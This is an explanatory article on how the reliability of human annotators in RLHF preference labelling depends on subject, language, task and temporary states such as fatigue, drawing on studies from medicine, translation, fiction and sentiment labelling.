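# Context-dependent annotator expertise in preference feedback

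## What does it mean for an annotator's reliability to depend on context?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. A language model, a program that produces text, writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person says which is better. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train the model to give answers more like the ones people chose. The people who compare the answers are annotators, though many papers call them teachers, raters or labellers.

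The usual mathematical model of preference feedback treats every choice as if it came from one person of constant skill. But annotators differ in skill, and a single annotator's skill also varies by subject. Context-dependent expertise means this second kind of variation. Someone who reliably picks the better of two Python scripts, for example, may do little better than chance when comparing two answers about tenancy law.

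### Preference labels and the reward model

A preference label records one choice between two answers to the same prompt (the user's request). Most later systems built on the method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test, and had them rank four to nine answers at a time. Every pair in a ranking counts as a comparison, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 labels. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

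Later collections recruit by subject. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public set of some 40,000 comparisons, required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair. Such hiring assumes that skill varies by subject, though it sorts people into only a few broad pools. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now often train on the result of the check. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this shift through successive training recipes. Preference labels remain important for everything else, including legal advice.

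Labels cover only the answers that somebody compared, while training needs a score for every new answer the language model writes. Developers therefore fit a reward model to the labels. It is usually a language model whose last layer they replace with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

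Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(3) is 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both leaves the probability unchanged.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty across labels, where the penalty for each label is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it is behind by 2. The penalty doesn't depend on who made the choice, so a label from a housing lawyer affects the scores as much as a label from someone guessing.

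### The rationality parameter

Write Δ for the reward gap, the difference in true quality between the two answers. The Bradley-Terry model gains a dial for the annotator when a number β, the rationality parameter, multiplies the gap:

P(A over B) = σ(βΔ)

An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β picks the better answer almost every time. When the reward gap between two answers is 1, an annotator with β = 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, since σ(2) = 0.88, and an annotator with β = 0.3 picks it 57% of the time. These figures rise to 99.8% and 71% when the gap is 3. They fall to 55% and 51% when the gap is 0.1, so even the more reliable annotator is then close to guessing.

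β can be read as the inverse of noise. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models an annotator's impression of each answer as its value to that annotator plus a random error, and the annotator picks the answer with the stronger impression. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) of spread τ, the chance of choosing A is σ(Δ/τ), so β equals 1/τ. The errors have a spread of half a unit of reward for an annotator with β = 2 and more than three units for one with β = 0.3.

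The formula has two limits that matter for expertise. First, it makes errors vanish as the gap grows, but people sometimes click the wrong button however large the gap is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an older fix, in which the annotator follows the formula 90% of the time and chooses at random otherwise. Second, the survey restricts β to zero or above, as most uses of the formula do, so the worst annotator it can represent is one who always chooses at random. It can't represent someone who prefers the wrong answer most of the time because that answer is longer or sounds more confident.

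### From one number to a function

The simplest version gives every annotator the same β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard practice treats β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback. This number has no observable effect of its own, because doubling it and halving every reward gap leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The plain Bradley-Terry model can therefore set β to 1 without losing anything.

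A more general version gives each annotator j a separate number, β_j. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, list several papers that do this, but object that one person may be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. Suppose a lawyer has β = 2 on legal questions and 0.3 on code, a programmer has the reverse, and both judge equal numbers of each, always with a reward gap of 1. Each is right 88% of the time in the familiar subject, 57% in the other, and 73% overall. The best single β is then about 0.98 for both. A model with one number per annotator would therefore treat the two as interchangeable, and anyone relying on it would have no reason to send the legal questions to the lawyer.

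In the most general version, β depends on both the annotator and the context, written β_j(x). Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) stated this version for preference feedback in *The Expertise Problem*, which gave the problem its name. They defined expertise as an annotator's ability to assess behaviour reliably by the annotator's own underlying preferences, and they let that ability vary with the pair being compared. The training algorithm has no direct access to the β-functions, so it must learn which annotators give the most reliable feedback on which comparisons, and choose both accordingly. Earlier work on crowdsourced labels had already estimated labellers' skill; the new step was to bring the choice of annotator into RLHF. The paper's annotators were four programs with β-functions that the researchers wrote by hand, so it defines the problem and demonstrates it in simulation but provides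 no evidence about how much real people vary.

Their definition combines things that are better kept separate. Here, reliability is how closely an annotator's choices follow the standard they are meant to apply, whether that is a written guideline or the law. Expertise is the part of reliability that comes from knowledge or skill in a given context. Context includes the subject, the type of task, the language, and the pair of answers being compared. State is a temporary condition of the annotator, such as fatigue, hurry or growing practice. A tired lawyer, for example, is temporarily less reliable but still has the same expertise. The x in β_j(x) stands for context, so a model that also accounts for state needs another input, such as the time since the annotator's last break.

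### Four reasons for two different labels

Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back. Answer A is three sentences long and says the landlord had 14 days to return it. Answer B says the landlord had 30 days, explains this at length, and adds a letter for the tenant to send. One annotator chooses A and another chooses B. These choices could have several quite different explanations.

The annotators may differ in knowledge. For example, the annotator who chose A might be a housing lawyer who knows that the law specifies 14 days, while the annotator who chose B does not know this and bases the choice on the helpful letter. The model represents this as a low β_j(x) for the second annotator on legal questions.

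Or the two answers may be nearly equal in value. If the tenant moved out three months ago, both periods have run out and the mistake does little harm, which the small benefit of the letter may roughly cancel. Then Δ is close to zero, and two excellent lawyers could disagree by chance about which answer is better.

The annotators may also want different things. Both know that 30 days is wrong, but one thinks a wrong date makes a legal answer bad, and the other thinks a tenant with a letter in hand is more likely to get the money. Their reward functions differ, so Δ is positive for one and negative for the other, and neither has made a mistake.

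Finally, the second annotator may also be a housing lawyer, one who would have caught the error in the morning but read only the opening lines at the end of a long shift. In that case, β was low because of the annotator's state that day, and it will recover.

Ignorance, near-equality and carelessness all push βΔ towards zero, and a single label is not enough to tell which of them is responsible. A product of 0.3 can come from β = 0.3 and a gap of 1, or from β = 2 and a gap of 0.15. The ordinary reward model takes only the text of the prompt and answers as input, so it has no other information about these causes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for everything that affects a label but is not available to the reward model. This is broader than context as defined above, because it includes the annotator's identity,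 values and random lapses.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of disagreement in language annotation, divides the causes another way, into those in the data, the task design and the annotator, and examines whether each produces systematic or random variation. This distinction is useful in the deposit case. A lapse at the end of a shift is close to random, while a taste for letters will recur in later labels, and a gap in knowledge may too.

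Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the best available count of these causes among real annotators in *Diverging Preferences*. In two datasets with several human judgements per pair, they found diverging preferences in 39% and 24% of pairs. They then analysed samples of the diverging pairs by hand, allowing for several causes per pair. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the sampled pairs from the first dataset and 44% from the second, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and that annotator error accounts for little of it.

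That may be right for everyday chatbot requests. But the count is weaker as a measure of missing expertise, because an annotator who cannot spot the wrong date in answer B will also choose by length and helpfulness. Someone reading the pair afterwards would see this as a preference for long answers. The readers also did not always agree with each other about the causes (Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was just under 0.6).

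### Agreement and accuracy

Most projects do not know the right answers to their comparisons, so they report how often annotators agree. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the people who produced their training labels. Two annotators who are equally accurate on every pair and make mistakes independently would agree this often if each were right either 84% or 16% of the time. Only the assumption that people do better than chance rules out the lower figure. Another group, whom the same team hired without a screening test, agreed more often, at 77.3%, but this is little evidence that they were better judges.

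The assumption of independent mistakes fails when people share a gap in knowledge. Three tenants who have never heard of the 14-day rule may all choose the answer with the letter, and so agree on the wrong label. Extra votes help when mistakes are independent. If three annotators are each right 88% of the time, their majority is right 96% of the time. But if an attractive feature of the wrong answer leaves each of them right only 30% of the time, their majority is right 22% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that further. Xu and Jurgens also warn against relying on majority votes for complex tasks, where non-experts may outnumber the true experts.

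Some evidence suggests that lay readers of legal advice tend to share preferences. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. This result does not show which advice was sounder, but it suggests that a panel of such readers could produce consistent labels for reasons unrelated to the law.

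Agreement is not a safe guide to reliability even among specialists. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that experts of similar background may agree highly while amplifying a shared bias. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that in one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues studied, two experts on the same item disagree 50.1% of the time. Annotators there could also declare a tie, so this rate is not equivalent to choosing at random between two options. High agreement can also result partly from filtering the data. Wang and colleagues report a weighted κ of 0.89 after keeping the three judgements per pair that agreed best and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart. They name this filtering as one cause of the high figure. Such a filter would remove the judgement of a lone specialist who saw what the others missed.

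Even published "accuracy" figures often measure agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) scored their annotators by how often they chose the summary that the researchers preferred, which was about 73% of the time. This is reasonable when the researchers are good judges of the task, as they probably are of short summaries. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that, when choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with their hired annotators only 38% to 46% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They cautioned that a model's success with the annotators who trained it does not show that those annotators' judgements capture what matters. Measuring accuracy directly requires gold items, which are comparisons whose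 right answer is known independently of the people being assessed. For the deposit question, the 14 days can be checked against the statute, but the worth of the letter cannot.

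## How much does the same person's judgement vary between subjects and languages?

The clearest test would be to give each annotator comparisons in several subjects and score every choice against known correct answers. If one person's accuracy fell from 88% on law to 57% on code, differences between people in ability or motivation could not explain the drop. Most published studies instead compare experts with lay people, which is weaker evidence because the two groups usually differ in more than expertise. Agreement figures from a separate pool of annotators for each subject are weaker still, because both the annotators and the questions differ between subjects.

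### Specialists outside their own field

GPQA (2023) comes fairly close to the clean design. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be hard to answer by searching the web. Other specialists then attempted the questions, some in their own field and some outside it. GPQA calls the second group "non-experts", but because they were specialists in another field, the comparison holds general ability roughly constant.

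*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly. People from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

If people either know the answer or guess at random, then these specialists knew 53% of the answers in their own field and 12% outside it. Choosing between the right answer and one wrong one, as in a preference label, they would be correct 77% of the time in their field and 56% outside it. For a reward gap of 1, this corresponds to a β of about 1.2 in their field and 0.24 outside it.

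The gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary requests, because the question writers tried to make the answers hard to find by searching the web. GPQA Diamond, a popular subset, exaggerates the gap further because it keeps only the 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Choosing among four options also differs from comparing two long answers, where an outsider may favour the one that sounds clearer or more confident and do worse than chance.

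Specialists also disagree with one another. The people who wrote the questions also supplied the answer key, so 65% is the rate at which one specialist agreed with another. It rises to 74% without the questions that specialists later identified as flawed. Specialists therefore disagreed with the key on 26% to 35% of questions, and outsiders on two-thirds. Language models have since scored higher than the specialists, but that doesn't change the comparison between people.

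### Variation within medicine

A whole field may still be too broad a context. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite research on medical training which found that a physician's performance on one case does not predict performance on the next. They also cite a study of 6,342 medical students in which about 80% of the error variance (the variation in marks that does not reflect a student's overall level) arose at the level of individual items. If judging answers is like diagnosing patients, then a physician who judges one medical answer well will not necessarily judge another well.

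Borgohain and Mariathas analysed data from HealthBench (2025), a test of the medical advice that language models give. Physicians decided whether an answer met a written criterion, so these are yes-or-no judgements, not preference labels. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than chance, but not by a wide margin.

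Physicians disagreed on 19.2% of cases about expressing uncertainty, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, and 30.0% of those about asking the user for more information. Their level of agreement is not hard for a program to match. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that on 3,000 of the examples, the language model GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than they agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681 on macro-F1, where 1 is perfect agreement).

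Differences in physicians' overall leniency, meaning that some say "met" more often than others, explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Which physician an organisation asks could still matter, because a cardiologist who judges heart cases well and skin cases badly could say "met" at an average rate. That kind of variation falls mostly into the 81.8% that neither the physician nor the criterion explains, along with ordinary inconsistency.

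In a further check, Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for particular physicians on particular criteria. The criterion's share of the variation fell by half, from 15.8%, and the unexplained part stayed the same. This tentatively suggests that about 8% of the variation arises because physicians differ in which criteria they judge more strictly, roughly three times the share for physicians overall. The result concerns strictness rather than accuracy, since nobody knows which judgements were right.

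The researchers also tested whether physicians disagreed less within their own specialty and found no effect. But the data don't include physicians' specialties, so the researchers inferred them from the cases each physician graded. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases belonged to the inferred specialty. The researchers call the test underpowered, so it is little evidence either way.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt left out information or used ambiguous wording. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was unsettled, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Some of the apparent limit on expert agreement may therefore come from asking experts to judge answers to incomplete or ambiguous questions.

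### The same people and a different task

One person's judgements can change with the task even when the subject stays the same. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to judge chatbot answers from Anthropic-HH, a public collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. In one task, the annotators rated each answer alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw two answers together and chose one or declared a tie. Each person judged answers to the same 40 prompts in both tasks.

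The researchers converted each person's ratings into the choices they implied. These matched the same person's direct choices 60% of the time, while two different people's direct choices about the same pair matched 59% of the time. On a weighted κ, which counts a tie as at most half a disagreement, people agreed somewhat more with themselves (0.50) than with each other (0.40). Judgements therefore varied nearly as much when the same person switched tasks as they did between people. The pairs that caused strong disagreement also mostly differed between the two tasks, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 would mean the same pairs.

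This is a strong design because the same people judged the same answers in both tasks. It has no gold items, though, so it can show that their judgement changed but not in which task it was better. The annotators also did the two tasks at different times, so some of the change may be ordinary day-to-day variation.

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), the same three readers scored 30 Korean essays on several criteria. They agreed more about the total score than about creativity or natural phrasing. All three gave the student essays a lower average score than the essays from any language model, but the gap ranged from 9 to 31 points, and the readers ranked the models differently. Reporting only their agreement on the total would have hidden how little they agreed about natural phrasing.

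### Trained and general readers of fiction

Creative writing has some of the best recent comparisons of expert and lay preferences. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) collected 10,920 blind judgements of pairs of short passages. In each pair, a person wrote one passage and a language model wrote the other, both in the style of the same well-known author. The readers were 28 expert writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated lay people recruited online.

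At first the language models worked only from instructions and examples. The paper's odds ratios imply that at this stage the experts preferred the model's passage for writing quality about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. Agreement among the experts was moderate, with a κ of 0.41 for quality and 0.58 for likeness to the author's style, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 among the general readers.

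A κ of 0.08 doesn't necessarily mean that readers were guessing. If readers are equally accurate on every pair and make mistakes independently, a κ of 0.08 fits readers who are right 64% of the time, and 0.41 fits readers who are right 82% of the time. These assumptions probably fail here, since the two groups leaned in opposite directions. If the experts' majority view were the standard, the general readers would be right less often than chance.

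*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found a similar split. Experts preferred the human passage for quality 82.7% of the time, compared with 44.0% for lay judges. Lay judges often explained their choices by saying a passage flowed well or was easy to follow, while experts often reasoned similarly to one another about what made the writing good. The lay judges may have been applying a different standard quite well.

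Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained the model on each author's complete works. Both groups now preferred the machine's passages for quality, the experts 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The experts' κ rose to 0.67, while the general readers' was still only 0.12. The change in the experts' preference makes it unlikely that they had simply been rejecting machine writing on principle. In the first round, they had disliked passages more when software could more easily detect that a machine wrote them, and clichés accounted for part of this relationship. Disliking clichés is partly a matter of taste, though it plausibly also takes skill to spot them.

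There are two reasons to be careful with the experts' agreement. The experts also wrote the human passages, and although none of them judged their own, people with the same training may share the same tastes. Literary quality also has no known correct answers to check their judgements against. Likeness to a named author's style is easier to check. On that question, the general readers were almost evenly split in the first round, while the experts chose the human passage about 71% of the time. I think this result is stronger evidence of expertise than the one for quality.

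Comparisons across separate studies are harder to interpret because the texts can differ as well as the judges. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two studies in which average readers preferred machine writing to human writing, and two in which literary experts preferred human writing. But both expert studies compared machine writing with the work of professional writers, while one of the studies of average readers used the work of average writers.

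### Separate pools for separate subjects

HelpSteer3-Preference recruited its more than 6,400 annotators by subject, so it seems a natural place to look for differences between subjects. Wang and colleagues report a weighted κ of 0.896 for general requests, 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code, and 0.857 for the multilingual part.

The first three figures are almost identical, but this does not mean that judging code is as easy as judging general chat. The team filtered every subject for agreement in the same way. More importantly, each pool worked on its own subject. The guidelines told general annotators to skip anything that required coding, so they produced no labels on code to compare with the programmers'. A specialist pool may well have been worth paying for, but these data can't show how much it helped.

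The lower multilingual figure is not good evidence of less reliable judgement either. Weighted κ compares the size of disagreements with the size expected by chance, which is smaller when people give milder ratings. The multilingual annotators gave milder ratings (standard deviation 1.70, against 2.04 for general requests). A rough calculation that allows for this suggests that disagreements were about the same size in both parts. The multilingual annotators worked for a different company, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its training, or easier prompts, may explain the milder ratings.

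The guidelines also told annotators to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so they would have skipped the tenant's question about a deposit. This caution is sensible, but it excludes several subjects where a lack of expertise is most likely to matter.

Agreement figures from unrelated studies do not show how much the same person's judgement varies, because the tasks had different annotators and different answer options. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects many such figures, including a κ of 0.72 for classifying why a paper cites another, 0.68 for checking factual claims, and 0.36 for detecting sarcasm. Crowd workers labelling the motives of characters in stories reached only 0.24 to 0.31 on Krippendorff's α, a related measure. Facts are plausibly easier to judge than motives, but *Counting on Consensus* warns that scores on different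 agreement measures are not always comparable.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

For languages, the most informative comparison of experts with others comes from translation. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, took news translations from a 2020 contest, some by people and some by machines. Professional translators and crowd workers scored them on the same scale from 0 to 6. Everyone was a native speaker of the language of the translation, so the groups differed less in fluency than in knowledge of translation. These are some of the average scores:

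| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, human translation B | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| English to German, human translation A | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| English to German, human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| English to German, best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| English to German, worst machine | 4.85 | 3.32 |
| Chinese to English, human translation A | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Chinese to English, human translation B | 5.03 | 4.29 |
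| Chinese to English, crowd's favourite machine | 5.11 | 3.98 |

The professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd workers gave almost everything about 5, and for Chinese they rated a machine translation highest. Each average covers well over a thousand passages, so random errors should largely have cancelled out. The crowd workers also placed the human paraphrase, a translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could, among the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues take this as support for the view that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check. Such a preference is a systematic error, so hiring more crowd workers would not remove it.

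The comparison is not perfectly fair, because three professionals scored each passage but only one crowd worker did. The professionals also agreed only partly with each other. A separate group of professionals marked every error in the same translations. The two groups largely agreed on which systems were best, but their scores for single passages had a rank correlation of only about 0.5. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between pairs of professionals in the group that marked errors was about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English.

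The error marking also gives some direct evidence about individuals. Six professionals worked on each pair of languages, and the researchers divided the documents so that each person should have found about the same number of errors. One German translator penalised errors of meaning 32% less than average but errors of fluency 27% more. One person working from Chinese gave close to the average penalty for meaning and almost twice the average for fluency. A single strictness score would describe either of them badly. As with the physicians, these differences show that people's strictness depends on the type of problem, but they don't show who was right.

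Professional judgement also seemed less dependable for translations from Chinese than from English. A project would need about 950 ratings per system to reproduce the full ranking of systems closely for English to German, and about 3,720 for Chinese to English. But the professionals' scores suggest that the Chinese-to-English systems were closer together in quality, so part of this difference probably comes from Δ rather than β.

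### Language learners

In *Rethinking Annotation*, Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022) tested whether 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian could judge text in the language they were learning. The tasks were to label the sentiment of a sentence, find names in it, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and answer questions about a passage. These tasks have an existing answer key, so they measure accuracy, but none of them involves comparing two answers.

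Native speakers matched the answer key on 8.53 out of 10 questions on average, missing about 15%, while learners matched it on 7.48. Learners with a dictionary did better than those with a machine translation (7.72 against 7.31). Learners found sentiment and names easier than inference and reading comprehension. Agreement, measured as overlap between pairs of people, was 0.77 among native speakers and 0.67 to 0.70 among learners.

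Intermediate and advanced learners did about as well on hard questions as on easy ones, while beginners tended to fail on the hard ones. Describing this pattern requires a reliability function rather than one number per person. Each learner did two of the four tasks, so the study could in principle compare the same person across tasks, but its main results are group averages.

Majority votes closed most of the gap between learners and native speakers. Out of 120 questions, the majority of native speakers was wrong on 19 and the majority of learners on 21.5 (an average over several groups). Voting helped the learners a lot but hardly helped the native speakers, although the comparison with individual scores is inexact because those give partial credit on two tasks. This is probably because the learners made different mistakes from one another, while the native speakers' remaining mistakes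 were shared. Some of those shared mistakes may have been errors in the answer key, since Yoo and colleagues list unreliable key answers among the main causes of apparent failure.

Annotators also need to know the culture. In reading comprehension, culturally specific expressions were one of the three main reasons learners failed, and some of the hardest passages required background knowledge. A dictionary may not help with either. The study did not ask fluent people from elsewhere to judge the same passages, so it did not test the effect of culture separately from that of fluency.

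Preference data projects usually recruit annotators by language, which doesn't ensure that they know the places they are asked about. The multilingual annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference lived in Spain, Mexico, Argentina and many other countries. A fluent Spanish speaker in Mexico can easily read two answers about renting a flat in Madrid but may not know which one describes how renting works there. The dataset also has no requests that combine its categories, such as a coding question in Korean, which would require an annotator to have both skills.

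### Tracing wrong labels to their causes

The studies so far measured how well people judge. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) instead audited the finished labels in Anthropic-HH to work out which were wrong and why. They compared each label with the scores of eight reward models that had done well on a public test. About 26% of the labels agreed with three models or fewer, and 7% agreed with none. The share that agreed with three or fewer was 39% for comparisons about harmlessness and 21% for those about helpfulness.

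The scores from these eight models are not gold items, although Yeh and colleagues call the models "gold". Such models learn largely from other preference data, including UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues point out that the language model GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels. Some of the 26% may therefore be cases where people disagreed with GPT-4, and the people may sometimes have been right.

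For this reason the second stage of the audit is more useful. Three new annotators rejudged 160 of the comparisons, with the option to say that both answers were good or both bad. They explained each decision, and the researchers sorted the problems into six causes. Where no reward model supported the original label and most of the new annotators also rejected it, 64% of the cases were plain mistakes. Where the new annotators disagreed among themselves, only 2% of the cases were plain mistakes. Most of those cases came from different thresholds for a good answer (37%), different criteria (29%), or questions that depend on personal taste (28%).

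This helps reconcile the audit with Zhang and colleagues' finding that annotator error explains little disagreement. They looked at pairs that divided annotators, and both studies found that disagreements on such pairs were mostly differences of preference. Plain mistakes are easier to see where everyone else agrees that the label is wrong. They need not be common overall, since even if 64% of all the labels without any support were mistakes, they would make up less than 5% of the collection.

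None of the six causes is a lack of knowledge, but the prompts require little of it. They ask for things like a Christmas present for a dog or a television programme for a three-year-old. In one of the plain mistakes, the user had asked for date ideas other than board games, and the annotator chose the answer that suggested board games again, which looks like careless reading. An audit of legal or medical comparisons might find quite different causes, provided the auditors knew enough to notice the errors.

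Agreement among the three new annotators was only fair to moderate, so their majority is not a firm standard either. A better audit would have specialists check the answers against a source before seeing any labels.

### Who judged what

Much of this uncertainty would be easy to reduce if datasets recorded more about their annotators. The definition of a preference dataset that Yeh and colleagues call standard does not include who made each choice. HealthBench gives each physician an anonymous number, which let Borgohain and Mariathas measure leniency, but it does not give specialties, so they could not properly test whether physicians judge better in their own field. Wang and colleagues publish the percentage of annotators from each country for each part of the collection, which does not show who made a particular choice.

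The problem extends beyond preference data. *Counting on Consensus* cites a review of 591 language datasets, which found inconsistent quality control and many papers that reported agreement without taking the annotators' expertise into account. With a few extra columns, a dataset could give each annotator an anonymous number and list their field, their languages and the country they know best. Researchers could then compare one person's choices in law and code, wherever the same person had judged both.

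## Does reliability change with fatigue, time pressure and other temporary states?

Reliability probably does change with temporary states, but there is little direct evidence, and little of it comes from people comparing two answers. To measure the effect of fatigue, time pressure or practice, researchers need a record of when each person made each choice, and ideally of the same person judging the same thing twice.

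### Agreement over a ten-week project

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. The work took about ten weeks, and software recorded the time of every label. Agreement fell from a κ of 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, this means two students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the seventh.

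The same three people worked throughout, which rules out the common explanation that later annotators were less reliable than earlier ones. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), where annotators labelled paraphrases in news interviews, those who joined later passed fewer quality checks, so quality can fall over a project without anyone getting tired.

Other explanations remain. The later Setswana batches coincided with tests and the end of the semester, and the students spread these batches over more days. The later tweets may also have been harder. Tweet length made almost no difference to agreement, which is some evidence against this, but tweets can be hard for other reasons, such as irony.

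The students also gave the same label more times in a row as the project went on, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were working on autopilot. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the students may have started to use one label more often. Drawing labels at random in the proportions of the finished dataset gives an average run of 1.6. Someone who used one label 60% of the time and two others 30% and 10% of the time would average about 1.85, even with full attention.

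The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. κ was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were spread over more than a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and read borderline cases alike. But all three students labelled the same tweet within a minute 901 times, which would be unlikely unless they had arranged to work together. If they sat in one room, they could have discussed the labels, although Abdulmumin and colleagues describe the students' work as independent.

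Speed did not predict agreement. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the largest speedup came well before agreement dropped. This is weak evidence about time limits, because the students set their own pace. People may hurry through easy tweets and slow down for difficult ones, which would hide any harm from hurrying. A proper test of time limits would assign them at random.

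Some of the extra speed probably comes from practice. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) treats each person's first 25 tweets as a separate phase because annotators speed up early in a session. The study stopped at the fiftieth tweet, partly to avoid fatigue. If practice also improves accuracy, reliability could rise and then fall within a session, and comparing the first half with the second might miss both changes.

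### Judging the same thing twice

If an annotator judges the same pair of answers twice, independently and with probability p of being right each time, the two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Someone who is right 88% of the time repeats the same choice 79% of the time, and someone who is right 57% of the time does so 51% of the time. However, an annotator who always picks the longer answer repeats every choice, including the wrong ones.

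Some judgements are quite stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original, whereas two random ratings would be that close about half the time. Different annotators agreed with each other much less, with an α of 0.37 for overall similarity. This stability may not extend to preference feedback, where annotators choose the better answer instead of rating similarity.

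In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for unstable judgements in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to "Hello".

They sorted these cases into four classes. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference but had to give a score anyway, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. Four were measurement artefacts, such as a high score for an answer that merely repeated the question. The last was a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

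Only the artefacts clearly look like lapses of attention. A non-attitude is closer to a reward gap of zero, and rest would not give someone a firm opinion about a greeting. The classes also depend on the researchers' interpretation of the content, since nobody asked the annotators why their scores had changed. PRISM's scores apply to turns in longer conversations, so the same greeting may have appeared in different contexts.

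The 44 cases also don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The paper's broader figures don't settle this either, because the main text reports inconsistent scores in 20% of 683 similar pairs from PRISM, while an appendix reports 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a way to check an annotator's consistency without repeating any comparisons. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The proposal is theoretical. Assessing one person would take many such triples, because random choices pass the check 75% of the time.

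### How many harm labels change

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This figure is based on ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), not PRISM. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people each scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They rated users' requests rather than comparing answers.

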